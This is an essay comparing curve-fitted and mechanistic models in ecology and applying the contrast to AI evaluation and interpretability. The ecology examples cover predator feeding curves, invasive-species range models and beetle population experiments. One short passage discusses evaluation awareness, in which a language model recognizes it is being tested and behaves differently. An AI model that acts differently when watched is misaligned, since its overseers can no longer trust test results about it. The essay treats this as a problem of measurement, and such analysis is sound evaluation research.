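# Phenomenological and Mechanistic Models as Guides to AI Behavior in New Conditions

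## What curve-fitted and mechanistic models are, in ecology and in AI

Ecologists build models to predict how living systems will respond to change, such as where a tree species will grow in a warmer climate or how many fish a fleet can catch without depleting the stock. These models fall roughly into two kinds. A phenomenological model, also called correlative or statistical, is a curve or statistical relationship fitted to the system's past behavior, without an account of what caused that behavior. A mechanistic model, often called process-based, derives the system's behavior from the processes that produce it, such as births, deaths and feeding. Either kind may predict well while conditions stay much the same. The choice matters more off-distribution, meaning in conditions unlike those the data came from.

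People who build and test AI systems can similarly either extrapolate from a system's test results or try to work out the computation inside it and predict from that. Ecologists have argued over this distinction for longer and defined its terms more carefully, so their version comes first.

### Two ends of a continuum

In *Process, Mechanism, and Modeling in Macroecology* (2017), Connolly, Keith and colleagues proposed definitions of mechanistic and process-based models. They knew of no earlier attempt to say what makes a model mechanistic, beyond containing mechanisms. In a mechanistic model, the state of the system is an explicit function of its component parts and their interactions. In a process-based model, changes in the state are explicit functions of the events that drive them. The logistic equation, in which a population grows more slowly as it nears a ceiling, is process-based because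 births and deaths drive the count, but it is not mechanistic because it contains nothing about individual animals. A regression of species numbers on temperature is neither, because its coefficients do not correspond to any event or entity in nature. Most ecologists do not make this distinction and use "mechanistic" for both kinds of model.

Both have causal structure, so the parameters of a mechanistic model refer to things that someone could measure without knowing the outcome to be predicted. A physiologist can find the temperatures at which an animal functions without seeing a map of where it lives, whereas the coefficients of a regression of the animal's range on climate have no meaning apart from the regression. Measuring a process's parameters directly is called forward parameterization. Inverse parameterization means inferring them from the behavior the model is supposed to predict,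 by adjusting them until the model's output matches that behavior.

Many models are partly curve-fitted and partly mechanistic, so they don't fit a two-way classification. A group of ecologists had placed species distribution models (models of where a species occurs) on a continuum from purely correlative to purely forward process-based. Critics objected that this blurred real differences. They proposed three classes, including one for process-based models with fitted parameters, which they thought combined the strengths of the other two. In their reply, *Process, correlation and parameter fitting in species distribution models*, Schymanski, Dormann and colleagues (2013) kept the continuum and pointed out that a combination can also accumulate weaknesses. Suppose a modeler fits a map of suitable habitat to where a plant now grows, then adds a realistic model of how its seeds spread. The plant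 may be missing from some places only because its seeds never reached them, but the fitted map will already have counted those places as unsuitable, so the combined model counts the limit on spreading twice.

In the same reply, Schymanski and colleagues bluntly criticize inverse parameterization. Process-based models tend to have many parameters, some of them hard to measure, so modelers tune the unmeasured ones until the output looks right. Schymanski and colleagues quote two atmospheric scientists, Randall and Wielicki, who call calibration "bad empiricism with a bag over its head". If the model's structure and independent measurements do not constrain the result enough, a tuned mechanistic model may transfer to new conditions as poorly as a correlative one, even though its mechanistic form makes it seem predictive. They consider a model transferable if it is useful elsewhere, and applying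 it elsewhere does not prove that it is. They checked 20 papers that their critics' side had cited as examples of transfer with one popular modeling program, and found no systematic validation in any of them.

Where a model falls between curve-fitted and mechanistic also depends on how closely one looks. Evans, Grimm and colleagues argue in *Do simple models lead to generality in ecology?* that a modeler who writes in a term to slow growth at high density learns nothing about why growth slows. Learning why requires representing the available food and space and how organisms use them, and letting the slowdown emerge. By this standard, the logistic equation is a description, though Connolly and colleagues class it as process-based. Any mechanistic model has some level below which its author wrote in a relationship instead of representing what produces it. Gustafson (2013), in *When relationships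 estimated in the past cannot be used to predict*, accepts this for models of whole forest landscapes, where modeling down to the molecules would be neither tractable nor desirable, and recommends putting the mechanistic detail in the parts of the model that will encounter novel conditions.

### Why a fit can fail in new conditions

Many different curves fit any finite set of observations closely, and curves that agree where there are data can differ by any amount elsewhere. Collecting more data in the same range narrows the choice of curve only slowly.

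A fitted curve also includes the effects of processes that nobody observed, and it stays accurate only if those processes stay as they were. For example, rainfall may predict where a tree grows in its native range because an insect attacks it in wet places. If people plant the tree where the insect is absent, as they have done with Australian eucalypts and acacias, the relationship with rainfall may no longer hold, even though the curve was fitted correctly.

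For these reasons, Evans, Bithell and colleagues (2013), in *Predictive systems ecology*, hold that ecologists should never use phenomenological descriptions to extrapolate beyond existing conditions. *Using ancient sedimentary DNA to forecast ecosystem trajectories under climate change* calls process-based models "theoretically superior" because feedbacks can tip an ecosystem into a state that is absent from its past statistics. Both arguments rest on principle, so they cannot establish how often, or how badly, fitted models fail in practice.

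A model's performance in new conditions is also hard to check. In *Theory, prediction and application*, Paniw, Cousens and colleagues (2023) distinguish prediction, which assumes that present conditions will persist, from projection, which estimates what would happen under conditions not yet seen. A weather forecast is a prediction, and a climate scenario is a projection. Ecologists can usually check a prediction soon, but they often can't check a projection for decades. A model's record on past data is a poor substitute for that check because, as Paniw and colleagues note, models that include mechanisms may reproduce past trends less well than pattern-fitting models and still forecast better.

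### An example: how many prey a predator eats

A formula that most ecology students meet shows all of this in miniature. Holling (1959), in *Some Characteristics of Simple Types of Predation and Parasitism*, gave an equation for how the number of prey a predator eats depends on how many there are. It is known as the disc equation because Holling worked it out for an artificial system in which people "preyed" on paper discs. The derivation, which Deng, in *Lecture Notes on Predation Functional Forms*, sets out in a few lines, is a time budget. Let *N* be the number of prey, *a* the rate at which a searching predator finds them, and *h* the time it takes to handle each one. In one hour a predator that eats *E* prey spends *hE* hours handling them and has 1 − *hE* hours left to search. While searching it catches *aN* prey per hour. So *E* = (1 − *hE*)*aN*, and solving for *E* gives

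*E* = *aN* / (1 + *ahN*).

If *a* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.02 hours (72 seconds), a predator with few prey around spends almost no time handling them and eats nearly half of them each hour. When prey are very abundant, it spends nearly all its time handling them and cannot eat more than 1/*h*, or 50, an hour.

An ecologist who knows nothing of time budgets might watch the predator at densities of 2, 5 and 10 prey. The three points appear to lie on a straight line. The least-squares line through the origin has a slope of about 0.46 and passes within 0.1 prey of each point. A second ecologist fits another classic curve, the Gause–Ivlev equation, which *Predator Functional Responses* (Jeschke, Kopp and Tollrian, 2002) describes as purely phenomenological. The fitted curve, 50(1 − e^(−0.01*N*)), also rises and levels off, with the same starting slope and ceiling as the disc equation.

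| Prey present | Disc equation | Straight line | Gause–Ivlev curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2.38 | 2.30 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 4.55 | 4.60 | 4.76 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 46.0 | 31.6 |
| 500 | 41.7 | 229.9 | 49.7 |

Over the observed range, ordinary noise in the counts would hide the differences. At 500 prey, the straight line is too high by a factor of more than five. The handling time alone is enough to reject that forecast without an experiment, because handling 230 prey an hour at 72 seconds each would take 4.6 hours. The Gause–Ivlev curve is off by a fifth, which may or may not matter. Small differences between curves can grow when a curve is part of a larger model. *Bifurcation analysis of the predator–prey model with the Allee effect* tried three similar curves for one term of a population model. The overall layout of possible outcomes stayed the same, but the outcomes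 for a given set of parameter values could differ considerably.

The mechanistic model has done better so far, but the comparison favored it because the disc equation supplied the true values. It fails when there is more than one predator, because predators get in each other's way. *Mutual interference is common and mostly intermediate in magnitude* (DeLong and Vasseur, 2011) describes this effect by multiplying *N* in the disc equation by *C*^*m*, where *C* is the number of predators and *m* is zero if they ignore one another and negative if they interfere. The paper collects 51 estimates of *m* from 37 studies. Among the 35 that came from unbiased methods, the median was −0.7, and only one data set was consistent with no interference. With ten predators and *m* = −0.7, each predator eats 0.98 prey instead of 4.55 when there are 10 prey, and 25.0 instead of 41.7 when there are 500. An experimenter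 who had measured *a* and *h* perfectly, but always with a single predator, could not have predicted this, because the extra factor equals 1 when *C* = 1, whatever the value of *m*.

Ecologists were slow to see how strong interference is because the original method of estimating *m*, as DeLong and Vasseur explain, treated feeding as proportional to prey density. Fitting a straight line to data that level off made predators look less efficient than they were, especially when there were few of them, and so made crowding look less harmful.

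Adding the missing process still leaves a choice between two formulas. One uses the factor *C*^*m*, which began as a description of data. The other again starts from the predator's time budget and adds the time it wastes on meeting other predators. Arditi, Callois and colleagues (2004) recount in *Does mutual interference always stabilize predator–prey dynamics?* that Beddington derived this second formula from the behavior of individuals, while DeAngelis and colleagues independently reached almost the same equation phenomenologically, at the scale of whole populations. An equation alone therefore does not show which kind of model it is. The two formulas also make different predictions, which could matter to a conservationist. With the wasted-time formula, predators cannot increase at all below a certain prey density, whereas with *C*^*m* they always can if there are few enough of them. Arditi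 and colleagues saw no clear direct evidence in favor of either formula.

Leaving something out of a model can be expensive when the model guides policy. Evans, Grimm and colleagues describe a simple model of rabies in foxes, which predicted that eradication at central European fox densities would require vaccinating 70 percent of the animals. Vaccination programs aimed for that level for about thirty years, although some populations got rid of the disease with as few as 50 percent immunized. *Interactive effects of multiple stressors vary with consumer interactions*, a modeling study of seagrass, argues that when a mechanistic forecast fails, the supposed mechanism is inadequate, so researchers at least know to look for a better one that explains the error.

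Even without new predators, the disc equation can lose its advantage if its parameters come from a fitted curve rather than direct measurement. If *V* = 1/*h* and *K* = 1/(*ah*), the equation becomes *VN*/(*K* + *N*), here 50*N*/(100 + *N*). This is the Michaelis–Menten equation, which plant physiologists use for nutrient uptake by roots. McNickle and Brown (2014), in *When Michaelis and Menten met Holling*, stress that the curve is identical and only the meaning of the parameters differs. *V* and *K* describe the curve's shape (its ceiling, and the density at which uptake reaches half of it), whereas *a* and *h* describe what the forager does. They converted published values of *V* and *K* for 45 plant species into encounter rates and handling times. The conversion is exact, but the results still come from fitted uptake curves, since no one measured the roots' handling times directly.

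That matters because a fitted *h* may not be a handling time. Predators also digest prey, and they can do so while they hunt. Jeschke and colleagues show that when both handling and digestion limit feeding, the maximum feeding rate depends only on the slower process, and they suggest that most predators are limited by digestion. For example, a predator that handles a prey animal in 0.005 hours and digests it in 0.02 hours can eat at most 50 an hour. A disc equation that matches this maximum must have *h* = 0.02, which is four times the true handling time. If the prey then grow spines that double the handling time, someone who interpreted the fitted *h* as handling time would double it to 0.04 and predict a maximum of 25 an hour. The real maximum stays at 50, because digestion is still slower. For this reason Jeschke and colleagues class the disc equation, in its usual fitted form, as phenomenological,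 whatever its origin. Fitting is still common practice. *Functional Responses of Three Insect Predators to Plutella xylostella Across Developmental Stages* estimates *a* and *h* from feeding counts by least squares, and sensibly warns about interpreting the handling times biologically.

### The same distinction for AI systems

Most AI models in wide use are neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. In a language model, the input and output are mainly text. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand, so developers learn what it does largely by trying it. A behavioral evaluation judges a model by its outputs on chosen inputs, for example by measuring how often it answers medical questions correctly or refuses requests it should refuse.

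The scores are observed data, like the counts at 2, 5 and 10 prey. They become a phenomenological model only when somebody extrapolates from them. The simplest way is to extrapolate along a flat line, by assuming that an AI that refused 99 percent of harmful requests in the test will refuse about 99 percent in use. More elaborate models, such as a curve of scores against task length, also describe outputs without explaining what produces them.

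In AI, proposed mechanisms come from mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a network's outputs by its internal computation. When a network processes an input, its internal units take on values called activations. Researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that carries out a particular task. They test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means disabling a component, or replacing its activations with others, and seeing how the output changes. If ablating the circuit removes the ability and ablating most other components does not, the circuit is a plausible account of how the network does the task, at least on the inputs they tried.

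Probes are harder to place because they use a network's internals but are themselves fitted to data. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations, such as whether a statement in the input is true. They often report how well it works as an AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If true statements in its training examples also happened to be shorter, the probe may have learned to detect length, and it will then fail for the same reason as the rainfall map of the tree. Using a system's internals is not enough to make a prediction mechanistic, so a probe without further evidence belongs toward the correlative end of the ecologists' line.

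Circuit models of neural networks can also become more like curve fits. A researcher who works out from the weights what a component computes, and uses this to predict what the network will do with an untried input, is doing something like forward parameterization. Another researcher may select a circuit because it reproduces the network's outputs on a few hundred prompts. This is closer to inverse parameterization, and the circuit's agreement with the network on those prompts is weak evidence that the two will agree on different ones. How far the comparison with ecology holds for neural networks is a separate question.

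A language model may recognize that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it has no obvious parallel in counting prey. If the model then behaves differently, its scores describe its behavior under test, and more tests of the same sort will only measure that behavior more precisely. The problem is similar in form to the one with the single predator, in that some variable had one value in all of the data and takes another value afterwards.

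### Four kinds of new condition

"New conditions" can mean several things for an AI system, and success with one of them says little about the others.

The inputs may be new while the network stays the same. For example, people may write to it in a language that the tests left out, or paste in a document far longer than any test item. This corresponds to the jump from 10 prey to 500. A correct account of the computation should still hold, unless the unfamiliar input activates components that were inactive throughout the tests.

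The surroundings may instead be new, as when a developer connects the same network to a web browser, lets it run programs, or gives it to users who argue with it for hours. Its earlier outputs then become inputs, and people and programs react to what it does. This is more like adding nine predators. Even a complete description of the network might not be enough to forecast its behavior, because some of the causes lie outside the network.

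Rare failures can first appear in deployment even when conditions match those in testing, because deployment involves many more trials. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million uses. A test of 10,000 independent cases has about a 1 percent chance of catching it, but in a service that handles 100 million requests a day it will happen about 100 times daily. If the test finds no failures, the evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below roughly 3 in 10,000. To assess whether the rate is lower still, an evaluator has to run far more tests, extrapolate from milder failures that do turn up, or make a mechanistic estimate, which means deducing how often the network will give some output from its structure rather than by sampling its outputs.

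Later models are the largest step, because the system itself has changed. A developer who trains a successor with more data or by another method wants to know what the findings about the old model imply for the new one. The ecological equivalent is a different species of predator. The disc equation may still have the right form, but researchers have to measure *a* and *h* again. Similarly, a circuit found in one network may not exist in the next. A trend line through the scores of successive models avoids that problem, but it is still a fitted curve, with one data point for each model.

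## Ecology's field tests: models fitted in one region and tried in another

Ecologists may have to wait decades to check a projection, but they can test a model sooner on plants and animals that people have carried to other continents. An Australian acacia planted in California encounters climates, soils and neighboring species that it did not have in Australia. An ecologist can fit a model to Australian records alone and compare the range it predicts in California with where the tree grows there now.

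The models in these tests are species distribution models. The modeler starts with records of where a species has been found and maps of environmental variables such as temperature, rainfall and soil. Collectors rarely record failed searches, so the modeler usually picks extra points from the map, called pseudo-absences, and treats them as places without the species. A correlative model uses combinations of environmental values to separate the recorded places from the pseudo-absences, then gives every map cell a suitability score. The AUC here measures how well those scores rank presences above absences.

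### What counts as a test of transfer

Most studies score a model on records held back at random from the region where they fitted it. Matsui (2026), in *Assessing the Transferability of Species Distribution Models*, tested how well such scores predict performance elsewhere. Matsui fitted MaxEnt, a widely used machine-learning program for correlative models, to three invasive plants, using records from various combinations of continents, then made 56 predictions for continents not used in the fitting. On the held-back records, every model had an AUC between 0.80 and 0.89, which ecologists conventionally call good. On the new continents, the AUCs ranged from 0.53, close to guessing, to 0.95. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero with 56 predictions. Held-back records tend to lie near the records used for fitting, so a model can score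 well on them even if the relationships it fitted don't hold elsewhere.

Records from a later date can also make the test too easy. Rapacciuolo, Roy and colleagues (2012), in *Climatic Associations of British Species Distributions Show Good Transferability in Time*, fitted climate-based distribution models to older atlases of 1,823 British plants, birds and butterflies and projected them 20 to 40 years forward. The mean AUC was a respectable 0.76, but the average species' presence or absence was unchanged in 87 percent of grid squares, so a model could do well by reproducing the old map. In the squares where a species had arrived or disappeared, the projections were right 51 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

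Both of these studies tested only correlative models. Studies that include a mechanistic model often omit a transfer test. For example, *From Suitability to Invasion Risk* (2026) uses cross-validation to compare correlative, mechanistic and blended maps for the red palm weevil. Cross-validation cannot show which kind would do better on another continent.

### Australian trees abroad

Higgins, Larcombe and colleagues (2020) ran the most detailed side-by-side transfer test of the two kinds of model in *Predictive ability of a process‐based versus a correlative species distribution model*. They modelled 664 acacia and eucalypt species that people had introduced outside Australia and that had enough Australian records. They fitted MaxEnt, a correlative model, and a process-based model to the same presences, pseudo-absences and environmental maps.

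The process-based model simulates a plant's growth at each location. For each month, it calculates how much carbon the plant takes in, how much nitrogen its roots take up and how much it grows as a result. The modelers specified in advance how each of these rates depends on conditions. Carbon uptake, for instance, rises with sunlight and soil moisture and then levels off, and it falls when the air is too cold or too hot. Whichever factor is scarcest sets the rate, so growth can be limited by cold in winter and drought in summer. The simulation runs until the plant's mass settles, and the model converts that mass into a probability that the species is present.

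Higgins and colleagues specified the general form of these responses but not the numbers in them, such as the temperature at which growth stops. Each species had 29 such numbers. Nobody had measured them across hundreds of tree species, so they estimated the numbers by fitting the model to the Australian records, a method called inverse parameterization. In another version, they replaced the photosynthesis part with an established photosynthesis model whose values they fixed in advance for all species, which left 21 numbers to fit.

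Only 46 of the 664 species had enough records outside Australia for a test. In Australia, MaxEnt had the highest median AUC, at 0.99, compared with 0.97 for both versions of the growth model. Abroad, MaxEnt had the lowest, at 0.59, which is little better than guessing (0.5). The standard growth model scored 0.73 there, and the version with fixed photosynthesis scored 0.76.

The maps for one species, *Acacia saligna*, illustrate these scores. Of its 322 records outside Australia, MaxEnt correctly predicted 69, the standard growth model 219 and the fixed-photosynthesis version 262. MaxEnt identified the Western Cape of South Africa but missed Ethiopia, Mexico, California and the Iberian Peninsula. These counts favor any model that marks a lot of the map as suitable, and in Australia the growth model tended to mark too much. But AUC, which does not improve when a model raises its scores everywhere,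 ranked the models in the same order.

Higgins and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the comparison. An AUC of 0.76 is not very good, and they describe the accuracy of all the models abroad as rather poor. Many of the trees are still spreading or are under control by land managers, so they may be absent from places that suit them. MaxEnt was run at its default settings, using the environmental data that the growth model needs. The pseudo-absences may also have mattered, because half of them came from outside Australia. Higgins and colleagues wanted to cover environments that Australia lacks, but a flexible model could learn from those points that foreign climates are unsuitable, and it would then do badly abroad for a reason that has little to do with biology. They list the choice of pseudo-absences among the decisions that could change the result.

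The comparison between the two versions of the growth model avoids most of these problems, because both need the same data. Taking eight numbers from theory, instead of fitting them to the tree's distribution, made predictions barely worse in Australia and slightly better elsewhere. This may be because the theory of photosynthesis is correct and therefore holds everywhere. A simpler explanation is that a model with fewer adjustable numbers is less able to fit chance features of Australian geography, whether or not its biology is right.

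### Booth's criticism and the second run

Booth (2021), in *A problem with variable selection*, argued that the comparison was unfair to MaxEnt. The environmental data were monthly, and January is midsummer in Perth and midwinter in Madrid. January conditions in Spain would therefore not match those used to fit a correlative model in *Acacia saligna*'s native range. Booth pointed out that the species grows naturally in parts of Australia with a Mediterranean climate, yet the MaxEnt map showed almost nothing suitable around the Mediterranean. When Booth reran MaxEnt with six seasonal variables, such as the mean temperature of the coldest quarter, the new map showed large suitable areas there.

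Higgins, Larcombe and colleagues (2021), in *Transferability of correlative and process‐based species distribution models revisited*, replied that they had already allowed for this by renumbering the months so that month 1 always followed the winter solstice. They had forgotten to do so for the map of environmental zones from which they chose sample points, but every model had used the same points. They corrected the map and repeated the whole analysis, adding a MaxEnt model with the 19 standard seasonal variables that Booth had recommended. They also downloaded the records from abroad again, which let them test 157 species instead of 46.

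| Model | Median AUC in Australia, second run | Median AUC abroad, first run (46 species) | Median AUC abroad, second run (157 species) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt, monthly variables | 0.992 | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| MaxEnt, seasonal variables | 0.988 | not tested | 0.628 |
| Growth model, standard | 0.971 | 0.732 | 0.703 |
| Growth model, photosynthesis fixed | 0.969 | 0.755 | 0.777 |

Booth was right that seasonal variables help, but they closed only about a third of the gap between MaxEnt and the standard growth model. The four models' ranking abroad is the reverse of their ranking at home. The second run used all 19 variables for every species, so it doesn't show how well MaxEnt would do if someone who knew each tree chose its variables. Booth's map suggests that this could help in some regions, although the map missed parts of Ethiopia where the species grows.

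### A draw, and a clearer win

An earlier comparison tested models in the other direction, into Australia. In *A comparison of absolute performance*, Shabani, Kumar and Ahmadi (2016) fitted six models to eight species' records from outside Australia and tested them on Australian records. The species included wheat, cotton, date palm and several invasive plants. Five of the models were correlative. The sixth, CLIMEX, adds up a species' weekly growth and stress under the local climate. Shabani and colleagues call it semi-mechanistic because modelers set its parameters partly by matching known distributions.

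No model was consistently the best. For the tree *Triadica sebifera*, a simple regression did very well and MaxEnt did poorly. For date palm, none of the correlative models did much better than guessing. Shabani and colleagues could not calculate an AUC for CLIMEX, so they compared it with the others only on the share of Australian records it predicted and the share of the continent it marked as suitable. CLIMEX was close to MaxEnt and the simple regression on these measures. They recommended combining several models instead of choosing one. The study is weak evidence about mechanism because it covered few species, CLIMEX was partly a fitted model, and farmers decide where wheat and cotton grow.

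The results for the correlative models are more informative because they bear on the more mundane explanation of the Australian result. Shabani and colleagues scored models by adding the shares of presences and absences each predicted correctly and subtracting one, so zero means no skill. Random forest, a flexible machine-learning method, scored 0.99 on the data used to fit it and 0.12 in Australia. The simple regression fell only from 0.54 to 0.49. Some of random forest's drop came from a strict cut-off for calling a place suitable, but its AUC also fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.72, the lowest of the five. A rigid model can therefore transfer better than a flexible one without containing any mechanism.

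Strubbe, Jiménez and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic models project bird invasions with accuracy*, compared a purer mechanistic model with correlative ones. They studied 20 mainly tropical and subtropical bird species, such as parakeets and waxbills, that people had introduced to Europe. The test was hard because, on average, more than half of the European records came from climates the species did not occupy at home. The mechanistic model calculates a bird's heat balance from its size, plumage, body temperature and metabolic rate, and the weather around it, to estimate how much energy it needs to keep warm. In the basic version, a place is too cold if that need exceeds 4.6 times the bird's basal metabolic rate. The traits came from museum specimens, published measurements and scaling laws. The parameterization was forward, because it used no records of where the birds live.

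The table gives the average results in Europe. The last column applies the same skill score to the two averages.

| Model | Occupied places predicted | Unoccupied places predicted | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat balance, one set of traits per species | 79% | 73% | 0.52 |
| Heat balance, traits vary within a species | 96% | 36% | 0.32 |
| Correlative: ellipse in climate space | 37% | 79% | 0.16 |
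| Correlative: regression | 58% | 47% | 0.05 |
| Correlative: regression trees | 70% | 33% | 0.03 |

The version that reached 96 percent also marked most of the unoccupied places as suitable, so the basic version is more convincing. Errors on unoccupied places are hard to interpret, however, since most introductions of pet birds date from the 1960s or later, and a parakeet may be absent from a town only because it has not reached it yet. Strubbe and colleagues note that their model left out chicks and the need for water, so it may mark too much of Europe as suitable. The model also used detailed estimates of the conditions around the bird's body, while the correlative models used standard climate maps, so some of its advantage may come from better data.

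When Strubbe and colleagues added habitat and food variables to the correlative models for the birds, the models fit the native ranges better but their forecasts for Europe got worse.

### How different the new conditions are

In *Outstanding Challenges in the Transferability of Ecological Models*, a 2018 review by 50 experts, Yates, Bouchet and colleagues concluded that whether a model will transfer depends most on how dissimilar the two environments are, though nobody knows how much similarity is enough. The distance between them is a poor guide. Conditions can be new in two ways. A place may be hotter than anywhere in the original data, or its temperature and rainfall may each be familiar but never have occurred together in those data.

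Higgins and colleagues used an index that covers both. It is near zero for conditions typical of Australia and above 1 for conditions outside the Australian range. Where the index was below 1, all their models were about equally likely to predict a foreign record correctly. As the index rose, MaxEnt's success rate fell fastest, the standard growth model's fell more slowly, and the fixed-photosynthesis version's fell slowest. So a test in conditions fairly similar to Australia's could easily have shown no difference between the two kinds of model.

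In *Paleorecords Reveal Biological Mechanisms Crucial for Reliable Species Range Shift Projections*, Van der Meersch, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern across time. They ran models of five European tree species back over 12,000 years and compared the maps with fossil pollen. They measured how unusual each past climate was by treating its seasonal temperatures and rainfall as a cloud of points and calculating how little it overlapped with the cloud for the twentieth century. Every model performed worse as the climate became less like the twentieth century's, but the correlative models declined fastest. The two kinds did not differ significantly over the last 8,200 years, but the process-based models were clearly better for earlier periods.

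Their design also separates the effect of a model's structure from the effect of how its parameters were set, which the Australian study could not do. They ran each of two process-based models in two versions. In one, the parameters came from direct measurements, published values or data on the process itself. In the other, they fitted all the parameters to the trees' present distribution, as they did for the correlative models. The fitted versions did as well as the measured ones in the most unfamiliar climates, and better in more recent periods. This counts against Schymanski and colleagues' concern that a mechanistic model may lose its ability to transfer when it is tuned. It also suggests that transferring well does not depend on having few parameters, since one of the models has about 80. But both models draw on decades of experiments on trees, and tuning may do more harm to a model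 whose structure is less certain.

The advantage depends heavily on one short period. Each simulation started 12,000 years ago, when the climate was least like today's. It placed trees only where the model predicted they could survive, then let them spread. When Van der Meersch and colleagues started the simulations 500 years later, the two kinds of model did equally well. They could not check the starting maps directly against pollen, so the evidence for the maps is that trees spreading from those places ended up closer to where the pollen is.

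A dissimilarity index covers only the variables included in it. For two of Matsui's three plants, the share of a continent with novel climate had no apparent effect on accuracy, yet the AUCs for those plants ranged from 0.53 to 0.94. Something else must have differed between the continents, perhaps a competitor, a pest, or how thoroughly people recorded the plants, none of which is included in a climate index.

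### Why mechanistic models also fail to transfer

Mechanistic models do not always predict better. *Field validation of multiple species distribution models shows variation in performance* (2025) reports a test of several models on the tiger mosquito *Aedes albopictus* at the edge of its spreading range. The statistical and machine-learning models did reasonably well, but the mechanistic model did poorly. One suggested fix was to let the number of mosquitoes a place can support vary, so the model may have left out a process that mattered.

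A model can also include the right process in a form that doesn't transfer to new conditions. Radchuk, Kramer-Schadt and Grimm discuss this problem in *Transferability of Mechanistic Ecological Models Is About Emergence*, a 2019 letter responding to Yates and colleagues. They describe the record of transferred mechanistic models as mixed and blame what they call demographic thinking. Many population models look mechanistic because they contain births and deaths, but the modeler supplies the death rate, which they call imposed, as a number from field data. The rate reflects the food, weather and crowding at the place and time of the fieldwork, and those conditions stay built into the model when someone applies it elsewhere. Radchuk and colleagues cite work on the winter deaths of shorebirds, in which extrapolating an imposed rate proved highly misleading.

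Suppose 10,000 shorebirds winter in a bay, and ecologists find by ringing and recapturing them that 5 percent die each winter. A model with this fixed rate predicts 500 deaths. If a developer then builds a port over half of the mudflats, the model still predicts 500, because it doesn't relate deaths to the area of mudflat. A different model might simulate each bird, which needs a certain amount of food each day, chooses where to feed, loses feeding time when other birds crowd around it, and dies if its reserves run out. This model calculates the death rate from the birds' behavior. When half the mudflats disappear, the simulated birds crowd together and more of them starve, so the predicted rate rises and can reach a level that no one has ever observed.

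A parameter can therefore fail to transfer even when it was measured directly. The 5 percent came from real birds and wasn't tuned to improve a forecast, yet it still fails. The single predator's feeding parameters failed in the same way once other predators arrived. A parameter transfers if whatever determines it stays the same in the new conditions. A bird's energy needs probably will transfer, but its chance of surviving the winter may not. For this reason, Radchuk and colleagues recommend building models from first principles such as energy budgets, photosynthesis and the tendency of animals to act in ways that favor their survival and reproduction.

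Bouchet, Peterson and colleagues, including many who wrote the original review, answered them in *Better Model Transfers Require Knowledge of Mechanisms*. They agree that prediction in new conditions requires an understanding of mechanisms, but doubt that ecologists can often supply it. Mechanistic models need so much data that people have built them successfully only for species that are popular, well studied or valuable, whereas managers most need transferred models where they know least. Modelers can borrow values from related species, but apparently trivial changes in a parameter can bias the results badly. They also point out that "one ecologist's first principles could easily become another's phenomenologies". In the model of the bay, the modeler might still impose how fast a bird eats at a given density of prey, and would have to judge correctly whether that relationship will hold.

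Bouchet and colleagues wrote in 2019 that mechanistic models had largely not been rigorously tested in new conditions, so their advantage over correlative models was still unclear. The studies of trees abroad, birds and fossil pollen all came later, and all three support mechanistic models when conditions are very different. The bird study also somewhat weakens the objection about data. A handful of traits, mostly related to producing and keeping heat, accounted for most of the heat-balance model's performance, and several of them could be measured from museum specimens. But researchers have measured basal metabolic rate in only about a tenth of the world's bird species and must estimate the rest from body mass. For the many species with even less data, Bouchet and colleagues expect the quickest progress from correlative models informed by well-established mechanisms.

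## Ecology's laboratory experiments, forecasting contests and fishery failures

A tree on a new continent faces many changes at once, so a field test rarely shows which change caused a model to fail. In a laboratory, an ecologist can change one death rate and hold nearly everything else constant. Costantino, Desharnais, Dennis and Cushing did this in the 1990s with the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. Their results are among the best evidence that a mechanistic model can predict behavior that hasn't yet been observed.

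### Cannibal beetles

Flour beetles eat their own young. Larvae and adults eat eggs, and adults also eat pupae. Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues (1995), in *Nonlinear demographic dynamics*, derived a model from these habits and fitted it to counts of beetles. Let *L* be the number of feeding larvae, *P* the number of pupae (including larvae that have stopped feeding and adults that have only just emerged) and *A* the number of mature adults. Two weeks later, the numbers are

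*L*′ = *bA* e^(−*jL* − *kA*)

*P*′ = (1 − *m*)*L*

*A*′ = *P* e^(−*cA*) + (1 − *d*)*A*

In the first equation, each adult would produce *b* new larvae if nothing ate the eggs. The exponential is the chance that an egg escapes being eaten, which falls as larvae and adults become more numerous. In the second, a fraction *m* of the larvae die and the rest become pupae. In the third, each pupa escapes being eaten by adults with probability e^(−*cA*) and becomes an adult. These new adults join the existing ones that survive the two weeks, after a fraction *d* have died.

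Costantino, Cushing and colleagues (1995), in *Experimentally induced transitions in the dynamic behaviour of insect populations*, used the model to predict what would happen if they changed the adult death rate, and then changed it. A longer account by Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues (1997), *Transitions in population dynamics*, lists death rates including 4, 27 and 50 percent of the adults every two weeks. Depending on the rate, the populations held steady, cycled regularly or fluctuated without repeating, as the model had predicted.

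In a second experiment, published in 1997, the team looked for chaos. A chaotic population fluctuates erratically even without outside disturbance, and two populations that start almost identical soon differ widely in size. The team fixed adult mortality at 96 percent every two weeks, compared with less than 1 percent in undisturbed cultures, and varied *c*, the strength of the adults' cannibalism of pupae. They could not change the beetles' appetite, so at each count they added or removed young adults until the number of recruits matched the number implied by the chosen value of *c*. In undisturbed cultures *c* was about 0.005, which gave a pupa living with ten adults a 95 percent chance of not being eaten. The team tested values up to 1.

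They kept 24 cultures in half-pint milk bottles, three at each of seven settings and three undisturbed, and counted the beetles every two weeks for 80 weeks. The table gives the model's forecast and the pattern in the counts for each setting.

| *c* | Chance that a pupa escapes ten adults | Model's forecast | Beetle counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Steady numbers | Tight cluster around the forecast |
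| 0.05 | 61% | Cycle of eight steps | Spread around a loop, as forecast |
| 0.10 | 37% | Loop that never exactly repeats | Spread around a loop, as forecast |
| 0.25 | 8% | Chaos | Scattered around the forecast pattern |
| 0.35 | 3% | Chaos | Similar to the forecast pattern |
| 0.50 | 0.7% | Chaos or a three-step cycle, depending on starting numbers | Mostly larvae or mostly adults, seldom many of both, as forecast |
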